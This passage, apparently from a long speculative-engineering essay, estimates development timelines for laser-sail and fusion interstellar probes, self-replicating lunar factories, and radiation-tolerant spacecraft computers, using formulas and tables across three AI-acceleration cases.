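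The engine would fire about 30 billion times in those 3.8 years, while the National Ignition Facility fires its lasers at most a few times a day. Fusion laboratories have tested some of the physics, but a rocket engine that uses it is still at TRL 2. The Daedalus team also planned to collect the roughly 30,000 tonnes of helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere.

The case for such a huge craft depends on how heavy the payload is. In a study described on Centauri Dreams, Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter estimate that a probe with human-level AI would weigh hundreds of tonnes, close to the Daedalus payload and too heavy for a Starshot-type sail. But they also find the payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090 if computers keep improving. Faster research might bring that date forward, and a mission planned around a fusion rocket could then switch to a sail before the rocket was ready.

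Antimatter rockets offer the fastest exhaust, because matter and antimatter convert their entire mass into energy when they meet. Even at perfect efficiency, bringing one kilogram to a tenth of light speed would use 2.5 grams of antimatter. Accelerators have made only some tens of nanograms, and nearly all of it disappeared soon afterwards. Storage is as hard as production, because antimatter tends to destroy any container it touches. So little is known about either that any estimate of how many rounds of testing they would need would be a guess.

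### How long flight tests take

Voyager 1 left the bubble of gas streaming from the Sun when it was about 120 astronomical units (AU) away, or 120 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A craft has to travel roughly that far to reach undisturbed interstellar gas and dust.

| Speed | Time to cover 120 AU |
|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 33 years |
| 50 km/s | 11 years |
| 300 km/s (a good nuclear electric craft) | 1.9 years |
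| 3,000 km/s (1% of light speed) | 69 days |
| 30,000 km/s (10% of light speed) | 7 days |

A cautious programme might fly a 50-kilometre-a-second craft to 120 AU, study the results and then build something faster. That first flight would take 11 years, while the programme's fastest craft would cover the distance in a week. Slow intermediate vehicles save time only if engineers can learn what they need while the craft are still near Earth. Benford expects builders of a laser array to launch heavier, slower probes first, as they add lasers. These launches need not cause a delay, because engineers can tell within minutes whether a sail can ride the beam. They could start on the next version while the first was still crossing the Solar System.

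A rocket takes longer to reach a tenth of light speed than to complete the distance test. At a constant 1 g, the acceleration of gravity on Earth, it reaches that speed in 35 days. At 0.01 g it needs almost ten years and travels half a light year in that time. It passes 120 AU after about seven months, at only 0.6% of light speed. An engine that weak needs a burn test lasting years, whether or not it is tested in flight.

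A stronger engine shortens the test but needs more power. A ten-year burn requires 1.4 megawatts per kilogram, a two-year burn 7, and a 35-day burn nearly 150.

The endurance test could take place in orbit, with two engines firing in opposite directions so that their thrust cancels. Robots could inspect the wear every month. Running ten pairs for a year would reveal random faults, but not a nozzle that wears through in the eighth year. A team could launch its starship after a test engine had run for only two years, keep the test running, and send the ship new operating instructions if the test engine began to fail. This might allow an earlier launch, but the engine would not yet be mature.

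### What engineers can test without flying

Particle accelerators already fire hydrogen nuclei at a tenth of light speed and faster, so engineers can test on the ground how interstellar gas will erode a spacecraft's shield. By running the beam at a higher intensity than the craft would meet, they can fit decades of exposure into days, with the usual risk that damage done this quickly will differ from damage done slowly.

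Dust impacts are much harder to test. At a tenth of light speed, a grain weighing a millionth of a gram carries 450,000 joules, as much as about 100 grams of TNT. Laboratory guns fire such grains at around 10 kilometres a second, and electrostatic accelerators get much smaller ones to about 100 kilometres a second, which is still 300 times too slow. Powerful laser pulses can imitate the heat of an impact but not all of its effects. Benford cites studies in which dust passes through a thin sail and does almost no damage, and notes that a sail could also fly edge-on to protect its centre. These are calculations, which can't be properly tested until a fast sail flies.

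Data links are easier to test. After a year at a fifth of light speed, a probe is 0.2 light years away, and its signal is about 450 times as strong as it would be from Proxima Centauri. The receiving station can use 1/450 of its telescopes to check whether the full system would pick up the signal from there.

Engineers can test braking at the target star less fully than any other step. A craft could slow down with a magnetic field that drags on the thin gas between the stars, and a fast probe leaving the Solar System could try this within months. A fusion craft could test stopping and restarting its engine near Earth. But nobody can rehearse the whole manoeuvre. After forty years switched off, an engine or magnet would have to start without help and bring the craft to rest near a star whose gas and dust nobody has sampled. Under the definition used here, a braking system can count as mature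 at TRL 8 before it has performed this full manoeuvre.

### Many probes in place of a series

Sails are light and each launch occupies the laser array for only ten minutes, so a team could fly many of them. Each launch uses 6 × 10¹³ joules of light. If the lasers turn half their electricity into light, one launch a day needs a steady 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and enough storage to release the day's energy in ten minutes.

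At that rate, 1,000 sails take just under three years to launch. If each then transmits for a year, it covers less than a twentieth of the distance to Proxima Centauri, but together they cover 200 light years, equal to 47 full trips. If dust destroys none of them, the team can be 95% confident that it would destroy no more than about 6% of probes per trip.

This works for hazards that are as likely to strike in the first year as in the twentieth. It would miss an adhesive that becomes brittle after 15 years, because none of the 1,000 probes would have flown that long. Parallel flights also help in choosing between designs. If each of 60 different sails had an independent 5% chance of working, there would be a 95% chance that at least one worked. But if all 60 relied on the same mistaken model of how the beam spreads through the atmosphere, they could all fail, and the team would have to correct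 the model and launch again. Launching many probes at once can therefore replace a long series of tests of known options, but some rounds still have to happen in sequence.

Fusion rockets gain less from parallel flights because even the smallest is large and expensive. Flying ten designs at once might be possible in Case 2, but flying a thousand would require industrial growth that these estimates don't include.

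### Estimates for sails and fusion rockets

For sails, the laser array sets the pace. Getting from today's arrays to one 100,000 times larger takes five steps of tenfold, which means four prototypes and then the full array. Suppose that each prototype, with its sails, would ordinarily take 2 years to design, 2 to build and half a year to test (with a range of three months to a year). The full array would take 8 years to build at today's pace, and the final flights a year (six months to two years). AI makes design 100 times as fast, as in the fusion estimates, and construction in Case 1 twice as fast:

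4 × (2/100 + 2/2 + 0.5) + 8/2 + 1 = 11.1 years

Without any speed-up, the same programme would take 27 years. Larger steps between prototypes reduce the number of rounds in Cases 2 and 3.

The fusion rocket's clock starts when the spacecraft fusion device is ready. Each round is a complete test vehicle that would ordinarily take 3 years to design, 4 to build and 1 to test (half a year to 2). The device estimated earlier has only enough power for a ten-year burn. It is quicker to build one more prototype with five times the power, which takes about 2 years in Case 1 and 1.4 in the others, and then run a two-year burn. In Case 1 this gives:

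3 × (3/100 + 4/2 + 1) + 2 + 2 = 13.1 years

| Target | Case | Rounds | Speed-up in construction | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-driven sail | 1 | 4 (3–6) | 2 (1–3) | 11 years | 6–28 years |
| Laser-driven sail | 2 | 2 (1–4) | 5 (3–10) | 4 years | 2–11 years |
| Laser-driven sail | 3 | 1 (1–3) | 5 (3–10) | 4 years | 2–10 years |
| Fusion rocket, after the device | 1 | 3 (2–5) | 2 (1–3) | 13 years | 5–40 years |
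| Fusion rocket, after the device | 2 | 2 (1–4) | 5 (3–10) | 7 years | 2–23 years |
| Fusion rocket, after the device | 3 | 1 (1–3) | 5 (3–10) | 5 years | 2–20 years |

The inputs to these ranges are combined in the same way as in the fusion estimates. The fusion rocket ranges include one to ten years for the final burn and any extra prototype.

Adding the time for the fusion device gives about 30 years in Case 1, 17 in Case 2 and 12.5 in Case 3. If the rocket's burn also served as the device's endurance test, each total would fall by about two years. These figures assume a vehicle much smaller than Daedalus. A full-size Daedalus would need far longer, because a complete burn test uses as much helium-3 as the mission.

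Sails are ready much sooner because they don't depend on fusion and their flight tests are short. Between Case 2 and Case 3, greater intelligence shortens sail development by less than a year, because building the full laser array and flying the last tests takes 2.6 years in both. But the sail in these estimates weighs a few grams and cannot stop. A mission to deliver a factory to another star needs either the fusion rocket or a far larger laser array and a way to brake.

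## Self-replicating factories that need no supplies from Earth

A spare part sent from Earth at a tenth of light speed would take more than forty years to reach Proxima Centauri, so a mission that stays there has to make most of what it needs. Such a mission could also make later trips easier. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes a Stephen Baxter story in which the first probe builds a beamed power station at its destination, so that later craft can use the beam to slow down without carrying a braking engine.

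A self-replicating factory counts as mature here once it has produced five generations of copies on the Moon or an asteroid using only local material. Only the mission itself could test such replication at another star.

### Closure and its arithmetic

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on a NASA study of lunar factories, divide closure into three parts:

- **Matter:** can the factory obtain every material and make every part of itself?
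- **Energy:** can it generate enough power, in the right form, to do so?
- **Information:** can it control all the work without outside instructions?

A factory that falls short on any of these is only partly self-replicating and must import some items. Even one that can make every kind of part may not make enough of them, or may make them too slowly. Engineers call the imported items "vitamin parts", and they are typically light and hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Early studies of space manufacturing estimated that they would make up 4–10% of the mass.

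The last few per cent matter because of a simple formula. If c is closure by mass, then

factory mass per imported tonne = 1 / (1 − c)

At 96% closure, each imported tonne supports 25 tonnes of factory. At 99% it supports 100, and at 99.9% it supports 1,000. Imports also have to grow with the factory. If a 100-tonne factory at 96% closure doubles every year, it needs 4 tonnes of imports in the first year and about 2,000 in the tenth. If deliveries stop, the factory stops growing when its stock of imported parts runs out, then decays as the imported parts already in use wear out. If those parts last ten years on average, a 100-tonne factory at 96% closure needs 400 kilograms of imports a year to stay the same size.

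The closure a starship needs therefore depends on its mission. A craft that carries 10 tonnes of chips and must build a 10,000-tonne factory can manage with 99.9% closure. A probe whose copies travel on to further stars needs 100%, as *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) points out.

Raw materials show why full closure is so much harder than 90%. Freitas and Zachary calculate the soil needed for each kilogram of factory as

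R = O / (E × I)

where O is an element's share of the factory, I its share of the soil and E the fraction that the plant recovers. An element that makes up 0.1% of the factory but only 0.001% of the soil needs about 108 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, at 93% recovery. The element with the highest R sets the total, because the plant can extract the others from the same soil.

A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s needs 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of factory to reach full closure, meaning that the soil supplies every element. A design restricted to 18 elements needs 45 kilograms. Either design passes 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less. To copy itself in a year at full closure, a 100-tonne factory would have to dig up 4,500 tonnes of soil with the 18-element design and about 300,000 tonnes with the 84-element design.

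Parts raise a similar problem, since a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. If each part on the factory's parts list requires r new ones on average, the final list is 1/(1 − r) times as long as the original. The list doubles at r = 0.5, grows tenfold at 0.9 and grows without end at 1. Ellery concludes in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that designers have to use as few materials, kinds of part and manufacturing processes as possible. AI could do much of this redesign without building anything.

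### The main designs

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in the 1940s and 1950s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his informal version, in which a robot surrounded by spare parts follows instructions on a tape to assemble a second robot, then copies the tape for the new robot. This answers an old objection that a machine's description of itself would have to include a description of the description, and so on endlessly. The tape doesn't have to describe itself because the robot simply copies it. Von Neumann later gave a formal proof for patterns on an abstract grid. But his robot is supplied with ready-made parts, so his work doesn't cover mining, refining or manufacturing.

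Later designs, including the NASA lunar factory, start from soil or rock. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes another, REPRO, a starship based on Project Daedalus. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a lunar industry that becomes independent of Earth in stages. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small probe that would copy itself at asteroids.

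| Design | Starting mass | Time | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year per copy, after a year of setting up | 100% as the goal, with imports as an option |
| REPRO | 443 tonnes landed | 1,000 years per copy | 100% assumed |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12–41 tonnes landed in all | About 20 years to independence | Electronics rise from 90% in generation 3 to 100% in generation 6 |
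| Borgue and Hein | About 70 kilograms, without spare parts | Not stated | About 70% |

Freitas and Zachary chose the one-year figure for the lunar factory as a trial value and then estimated what machinery would fit, so it is weak evidence for a forecast. In their design, robots melt the soil into paving slabs, dig up ore and carry it to a chemical plant. Other machines turn the refined materials into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary call their mass figures crude estimates. The study did not produce a complete list of parts, down to the screws, which would be needed to prove that the factory could make them all.

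The thousand years REPRO would need to copy itself are also largely assumed. Its seed would land on a moon of a giant planet and grow into a 346,000-tonne factory in 500 years, doubling every 52 years. The factory would then spend another 500 years building the next ship and collecting 10 million tonnes of fuel for it. Freitas assumed both periods and about a tenfold improvement in technology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes his study as the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating interstellar probe, but notes that he ignored nanotechnology.

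Freitas's calculations show that making electronics is the bottleneck. Robots that make ordinary parts produce their own weight in about a week, but robots that make electronics need 32 years, at rates he took from the chip plants of the time. Starting with enough electronics robots would have more than doubled the mass of the seed, so Freitas has robots make only more robots for the first 267 years, then switches them to electronics.

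Metzger and colleagues avoid the same bottleneck by importing electronics until the lunar industry can make its own. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes. The machines it builds are cruder and 2.5 times as heavy, because early lunar alloys would be weak. Later generations gradually catch up with machines made on Earth. People operate the robots from Earth until the robots can work alone. The model leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators.

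It also depends on fast 3D printers. Metzger and colleagues assume each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15, which could stretch a generation to ten years. A machine's minimum copying time is its mass divided by its hourly output. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time takes six months to print its own weight (the paper gives three, but its inputs imply six). Adding more printers doesn't help, because each has to print its own weight too. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting metal in them, which should easily reach a kilogram an hour.

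Closure percentages can be misleading. Each copy of Borgue and Hein's probe needs 23 kilograms of chips, solar cells and other parts from Earth. An ordinary probe without the mining and manufacturing equipment would weigh only 25 kilograms, so each copy saves about 2 kilograms of launch mass. They estimate that launch costs, excluding development, break even after about 17 copies, or 7 if closure rises to 75%. Some of the probe's navigation also still relies on people on Earth.

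### The state of the parts in 2026

Astronauts have had a 3D printer for plastic on the International Space Station since 2014, and a European printer made the first metal parts there in 2024. Both printers used material from Earth. On the ground, several teams have fused simulated lunar soil into bricks and paving. These are useful for foundations, but a factory also needs gears, pipes and motors.

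Oxygen extraction is further along than metal production. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. In 2023 NASA engineers extracted oxygen from simulated lunar soil in a vacuum chamber. The same year, Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells and wire by passing a current through molten simulated soil. No mission seems to have extracted oxygen or metal from soil on the Moon itself. Mining asteroids is harder still. The Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions together brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material, while one copy of Borgue and Hein's small probe would need 47 kilograms of processed material.

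Companies that manufacture in orbit mostly aim to make products to sell on Earth. Varda Space Industries, for example, grew crystals of an HIV drug in a capsule that landed in Utah in 2024. Such flights test automated production in weightlessness, but nobody is using them to make the production equipment itself.

Assembly also falls short, since robots in late 2026 can do only some of a technician's work. RepRap, a 3D printer designed to copy itself, can print only the plastic parts of a copy. According to Ellery, it would still have to make the metal rods, motors, sensors and electronics, and then put them together. Ellery regards the motor as the key part because pumps, drills, lathes and robot arms all need one. His first printed motor failed because its rough plastic layers rubbed against each other too much.

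Computer chips are the hardest parts for a self-replicating factory to make for itself. A modern chip plant costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes, and Ellery rules it out for a self-replicating system. A single state-of-the-art lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto silicon, weighs about 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire lunar seed factory. Ellery considers vacuum tubes instead. They could control simple machinery, but replacing the 10 billion transistors in a modern processor would take 10,000 tonnes of tubes, even at one gram each.

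The smallest credible chip plant is probably something like Minimal Fab, a Japanese system that processes half-inch silicon wafers in cabinets about 30 centimetres wide, without a clean room. It can make features of around a micrometre, similar in size to those on 1980s chips. Such chips could control motors and sensors but not run AGI. The plant also uses purified silicon, gases and light-sensitive coatings from outside suppliers, so a self-replicating factory would need equipment to make those too.

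Designers could avoid some of this by giving each machine a simple local chip and controlling them all by radio from a few imported computers. The imports might then weigh kilograms instead of tonnes, provided the computers survive years of radiation.

Other parts make closure difficult for different reasons. Bearings and optical instruments need surfaces more precise than the tools that first shape them. Strong permanent magnets need rare-earth elements, which are scarce in lunar soil, so Ellery prefers motors that use only coils. Nuclear fuel is even scarcer. Asteroids contain 0.1 to 0.35 parts per million of uranium and thorium, according to Borgue and Hein. At 0.2 parts per million, extracting a kilogram of uranium requires processing 5,000 tonnes of rock, and less than 1% of that uranium is the isotope that fuels most reactors. Near a star, solar cells are a much easier way to achieve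 energy closure.

### Why testing takes several generations

A factory can make one working copy and still have a defect that eventually ends the line. Suppose that each generation's machine tools are 2% less accurate than their parents', and that the factory stops working once they are more than 10% off. After five generations the error is 9.6%, so every factory works. The sixth generation reaches 11.4% and fails. The shortest possible proof takes

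number of generations × replication time

which is five years for five generations at one year each. In this example, even that would be one generation too short. Freitas gives roughly a thousand years as the time to test REPRO in the Solar System, and he recognises that defects could build up to a lethal level.

Instructions are easier to protect than hardware. REPRO carries six copies of its plans and compares them before passing them on, so that damage to one copy doesn't spread. To correct errors in its tools instead of inheriting them, a factory needs a reference that stays the same from one generation to the next. The wavelength of a particular colour of light can serve as a standard of length that never wears. The factory can also make accurate surfaces from less accurate ones, as machinists do, for instance by grinding three plates against one another in turn until all three are flat.

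Engineers can check for this quickly by introducing a known fault on purpose. If they start the factory in the example with tools that are 8% off, the first copy works and the second fails, so the defect shows up within two years. If the first copy's tools are better than the parent's, the factory is correcting the error. Such tests could replace many generations of testing, but only for faults that someone has thought of.

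Smaller replicators could copy themselves faster. A machine a tenth as long, with parts moving at the same speed, can in principle process its own weight in a tenth of the time, because each movement covers a tenth of the distance. A copy that takes a year at full size would take about five weeks. However, Freitas and Zachary estimate that the smallest practical version of their chemical plant would weigh about a tonne, and a smaller machine needs finer tolerances for the same relative accuracy.

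Engineers could also test parts of the factory separately. A workshop that makes motors for its own machine tools might complete a generation in a month if people supplied its metal and chips. Several such workshops, running in parallel, could each complete ten generations within a year. These tests would miss faults that arise only when all the parts work together, such as acid vapour from the chemical plant slowly ruining the chips. The whole factory would therefore still have to go through some generations one after another, even in Case 3.

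### What bacteria prove

Bacteria such as *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, and many can grow on little more than sugar, salts and water. They show that physics allows complete self-replication from simple ingredients. Ellery has argued for engineering machines that emulate life, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*.

But Denain and Ho's doubts about using fruit flies to predict how fast machines could multiply apply to bacteria too. Bacteria build themselves from molecules that drift into place over distances of about a micrometre, whereas a factory has to dig up, melt, cut and carry its materials. Bacteria live in water at mild temperatures and don't make steel, solar panels or processors. A colony can also survive the failure of most of its members and regrow in hours. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years or more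 to produce bacteria.

The world economy is a closer comparison, because it makes all its own machines, including chips, from the Earth's materials. It weighs about a trillion tonnes, mostly buildings and roads, and at 3% growth a year it takes 23 years to double. A bacterium can also make all its own parts and weighs only a trillionth of a gram, but it contains no chips. Nobody knows how small a system that makes its own chips can be. Metzger and colleagues favour a network of specialised sites over a single self-contained factory, so that one chip plant could supply the whole Moon. Such a network is easier to build up than a single factory but harder to pack into a starship.

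### Estimates for Earth and the Moon

Each test round here is a complete factory that has to make one copy of itself. If the last round succeeds, its copy counts as the first of the G generations in the final test. With a replication time of t years, the schedule formula becomes

T = n(D/a + B/b + t) + (G − 1)t

The first target is a factory on Earth that works from simulated lunar soil and gets no other supplies. Each round would ordinarily take 3 years to design and 3 to build. The replication time is 1 year (with a range of six months to 2 years), and the final test covers 5 generations (3 to 10). AI makes design 100 times as fast, as before. Case 1 needs the most rounds, because a factory that copies itself needs capable robots and Case 1 starts without them. With six rounds and construction twice as fast, the formula gives

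6 × (3/100 + 3/2 + 1) + 4 × 1 = 19.2 years

Without any speed-up, the same programme would take 46 years.

The lunar programme adapts the factory to dust, vacuum and long nights. Each round would take 2 years to design and 2 to build. Metzger and colleagues estimate that solar-powered equipment at the best polar sites could run about 70% of the time, so the replication time rises to 1.5 years (9 months to 3 years).

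| Target | Case | Rounds | Speed-up in construction | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory on Earth | 1 | 6 (4–10) | 2 (1–3) | 19 years | 7–68 years |
| Factory on Earth | 2 | 3 (2–6) | 5 (3–10) | 9 years | 3–36 years |
| Factory on Earth | 3 | 2 (1–4) | 5 (3–10) | 7 years | 2–30 years |
| Lunar factory, after Earth | 1 | 3 (2–5) | 2 (1–3) | 14 years | 4–52 years |
| Lunar factory, after Earth | 2 | 2 (1–3) | 5 (3–10) | 10 years | 2–38 years |
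| Lunar factory, after Earth | 3 | 1 (1–2) | 5 (3–10) | 8 years | 2–34 years |

The two programmes together take about 33 years in Case 1, 19 in Case 2 and 15 in Case 3. These estimates are the least certain so far, because nobody has built a complete replicator from which to estimate the number of rounds or the replication time. A team could save four years in every case by starting the lunar programme as soon as the factory on Earth has made its first good copy, but it would risk sending a design with a hidden defect.

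A factory on an asteroid in constant sunlight could replicate itself in one year, but each round would add about two years of travel. The second programme would then take 16, 11 or 7 years in the three cases, close to the lunar figures.

In Case 3, waiting for factories to copy themselves takes up 13.5 of the 15 years, so greater intelligence would help most by making the factory copy itself faster. If the replication time fell to three months on Earth and four and a half months on the Moon, the Case 3 total would drop to about five years. The casting that Metzger and colleagues suggest would help with metal parts, but the factory would also need much faster ways to make electronics.

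A mission that brings its own chips has an easier task. If leaving out the chip plant halved the number of rounds on Earth in Case 1, that programme would take about 12 years instead of 19. But the factory could then grow only until its chips ran out, which may be enough for a single base but not for probes that copy themselves from star to star.

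## Radiation-tolerant computers and control without human help

A starship's chips have to work for decades in radiation. The craft also has to make its own decisions, because it can't wait years for an answer from Earth. AGI nearly solves the decision-making problem, but the hardware still has to pass tests that take time.

The technology counts as mature here once a full-size computer has passed its radiation tests and then run a craft in deep space for two years without human help. That is TRL 8 rather than 9, because only the mission itself can prove that the computer lasts for decades.

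### How radiation damages a chip

Radiation knocks electrons loose in the thin insulating layers of transistors, and some of the positive charge left behind gets trapped. This charge builds up over the years until the transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers call the energy absorbed from the radiation the total ionising dose and measure it in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram, and a krad is 1,000 rads.

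Protons and neutrons also knock atoms out of the silicon crystal, as neutrons do in the wall of a fusion reactor. This displacement damage reduces the power of solar cells and makes camera sensors noisier.

Even a single heavy cosmic ray, such as an iron nucleus, leaves a dense trail of charge that can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. According to Move the Needle's *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026), the device may keep working with the wrong value until something corrects or overwrites it. In a latch-up, which is more dangerous, the particle triggers a short circuit that can burn out the chip unless the power is cut quickly.

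The total radiation dose on the voyage itself is fairly small. An instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 18 rad a year on the way to Mars. The dose is higher between the stars, where the Sun's magnetic field no longer deflects cosmic rays, but even at five times the Curiosity rate, a craft would receive less than 4 krad in 42 years. The interstellar gas adds little, because about a fifth of a millimetre of aluminium stops its hydrogen nuclei at a tenth of light speed. The craft's own fusion drive or the frequent flares of Proxima Centauri could deliver larger doses.

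### How engineers protect computers

One defence against radiation is to change how memory chips store data. *The Flash Memory That Space Can't Destroy* (Thompson, 2026) describes a memory that withstands a dose equivalent to 100 million X-rays. Ordinary flash memory stores each bit as trapped charge, which radiation can disturb. This memory relies instead on ferroelectricity, the ability of some materials to hold an electric polarisation without power.

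A common error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the computer correct one flipped bit in each group but not two. The computer therefore has to scrub its memory, which means regularly reading through it and repairing single errors before a second bit flips in the same group. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on any day, a gigabyte of memory scrubbed daily has about a 0.5% chance of an uncorrectable error during a 42-year voyage. Without scrubbing, it would have about 75 uncorrectable errors by the end of the voyage.

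Three computers can correct calculation errors by doing the same work and using the majority result. If each computer independently makes a mistake once in a million steps, two will be wrong on the same step only about three times in a trillion.

Voting is less useful against permanent failures. Suppose computers fail at a constant rate that gives each a 37% chance of surviving the voyage. A voting group of three that needs two working computers has only a 31% chance of surviving. One running computer with two spares has a 92% chance if the spares don't age while switched off.

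Shielding stops most solar particles, but many cosmic rays pass through it and create showers of new particles. Shielding therefore reduces the total dose more than the number of bit flips. Heat or an electric current can undo some damage by freeing trapped charge and letting displaced atoms move back, a process called annealing. After radiation near Jupiter disabled the Galileo probe's tape recorder in 2002, engineers revived it by running current through a damaged light-emitting diode.

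No single defence covers everything. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining error correction and scrubbing with repeated calculations, saved checkpoints and checks that the final answers make sense.

### How far space processors trail commercial chips

The RAD750, a radiation-hardened processor used on many major missions, runs at 200 megahertz and performs just over 400 million instructions a second. NASA wants the RAD750's successor, the High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor (HPSC), to be at least 100 times as capable as current flight computers. Space Daily's *A NASA processor now being tested at JPL* (2026) reports that early tests at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) point to a 500-fold gain, but that the chip had not finished qualification by August. Its manufacturer, Microchip, rates it for a dose of 100 krad and has tested it to 200 krad, according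 to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor*.

HPSC can do up to two trillion simple AI operations a second. Intel's space-grade Starfire chip can do up to 75 trillion and uses one of the company's newest manufacturing processes, as James reports in *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (2026). Hardened chips have usually lagged commercial ones by several generations, so Starfire suggests the gap is narrowing.

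Companies that want to put data centres in orbit mostly avoid hardened chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) argues that hardening costs too much and slows the chips down. Starcloud, a start-up, launched an NVIDIA H100 processor in November 2025. According to *Space-CIM* (2026), it was the first H100 used in space, and it trained a small language model there. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a system of 72 AI processors for satellites, developed with SpaceX. Each satellite should perform up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Per processor, that is about 25,000 times HPSC's rating, although Kyber Galaxy reaches it with less precise arithmetic.

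The most detailed radiation results for such chips come from Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for AI satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested one of Google's AI processors in a proton beam and reported the results in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They expect a shielded satellite in low orbit to absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year life. The processor's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, but the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures, even at 15,000 rad. That leaves a comfortable margin for five years in orbit, but a smaller one for a voyage that could bring almost 4,000 rad.

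The processor also made a silent error, a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rad. In orbit, each chip would make roughly nine such errors a year. A chip that answers one question a second would get about one in three million wrong, which is probably acceptable. But a single AI spread over 10,000 such chips would make a silent error every six minutes, so it would need checks throughout its calculations. The beam contained only protons, and heavier cosmic rays deposit far more charge.

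These satellites have to last about five years, after which their owners can replace them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching extra chips to cover failures, because technicians can't swap broken ones in orbit as they do on Earth.

### When a fast test misleads

The time for a total-dose test is the dose divided by the dose rate. Engineers commonly use about 50 rad a second for ordinary parts. For parts that degrade more when the dose arrives slowly, they use 0.01 rad a second or less.

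| Dose | Time at 50 rad/s | Time at 0.01 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 krad, a 42-year voyage | 80 seconds | 4.6 days |
| 100 krad, HPSC's rating | 33 minutes | 116 days |
| 1,000 krad, a badly shielded spot near a reactor | 5.6 hours | 3.2 years |

Slow tests are needed mainly for bipolar chips, which amplify signals and regulate voltages. Under intense radiation, charge builds up so quickly in their insulation that it holds back some of the reactions that cause lasting damage at the boundary with the silicon. When the dose builds up slowly, those reactions continue. A chip that survives 100 krad in half an hour may therefore fail at a much lower dose in space.

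Many digital chips show the opposite error, where a fast test makes them look worse than they are because trapped charge has no time to leak away. Engineers often bake such chips for a week and test them again. Baking can also expose a hidden fault, because it removes the trapped charge but leaves defects at the boundary, and the effects of the two may have been cancelling each other out.

Even the slow test, at 0.01 rad a second, delivers radiation about 3,500 times faster than a starship's chips would absorb it at 90 rad a year. In some parts, the damage from a given dose keeps increasing as the rate falls below the test's level. AI could model these effects and suggest better tests, but it would need slow measurements to check the models.

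### The shortage of heavy-ion beams

Engineers test for single-particle effects differently, by using an accelerator to fire heavy ions at a working chip. Each ion does its damage almost at once, so the ions can strike much more often than they would in space. FRIB, an accelerator laboratory at Michigan State University, estimates the effects of decades of exposure within minutes (FRIB 2026). Engineers divide the number of errors by the number of ions per square centimetre to get the chip's cross-section, its effective size as a target. Multiplying this by the rate at which particles arrive in space gives the expected error rate.

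Radiation test results can depend on the accelerator. Waets (2026), in *HEARTS and HEARTS++, the present and future of radiation effects testing*, describes a chip whose latch-up results at CERN, the European physics laboratory, differed significantly from those at two other sites. After researchers accounted for the mix of particles in CERN's beam, the CERN results agreed with those from one of the other sites to within a factor of two.

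Waiting for beam time can take much longer than the test itself. In 2018, the National Academies' *Testing at the Speed of Light* found that waits of six to twelve months were common in the United States. LaBel (2024), in *Single Event Effects (SEE) Testing in the United States*, estimated that demand exceeded supply by more than 5,000 hours a year. FRIB has since added a refurbished 1980s cyclotron and now offers up to 6,000 hours a year, which should ease the shortage of ordinary beams.

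High-energy beams are scarcer. Modern chips often need them because they have many layers inside thick packages, and ordinary ions stop within a millimetre. LaBel, Avery and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need High-Energy, Heavy Ions*, expect about 40% of all test hours to need high-energy ions by 2030. They count only one suitable American site, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which has about 1,500 hours a year for electronics. CERN gave 17 outside teams a total of 204 hours in 2025, or 12 hours each. CERN says its third test campaign, in September 2026, included packaged AI chips.

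New accelerators could remove most of the shortage, but probably not before the mid-2030s. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A proposed facility for reproducing the space radiation environment* describes one that would provide more than 5,000 hours a year. CERN's proposed facility would add over 2,000 hours, starting in 2034. Neither is certain to go ahead. A high-energy beamline planned at FRIB would let engineers test more kinds of chip, but LaBel notes it would not increase the laboratory's total hours.

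The shortage would barely affect a starship programme that had priority. Twenty 12-hour sessions a year would use 240 hours, about a sixth of Brookhaven's present supply. The greater risk in Case 1 is that AI designs so many new chips, for every purpose, that demand for testing grows faster than supply. Lasers and X-rays can imitate some particle strikes and screen out poor designs first, though LaBel considers neither a perfect substitute. In Case 2, robots could build more accelerators. CERN's plan allows six years from the first parts to the first users. Building five times as fast would cut that to just over one year.

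### What spacecraft decide for themselves

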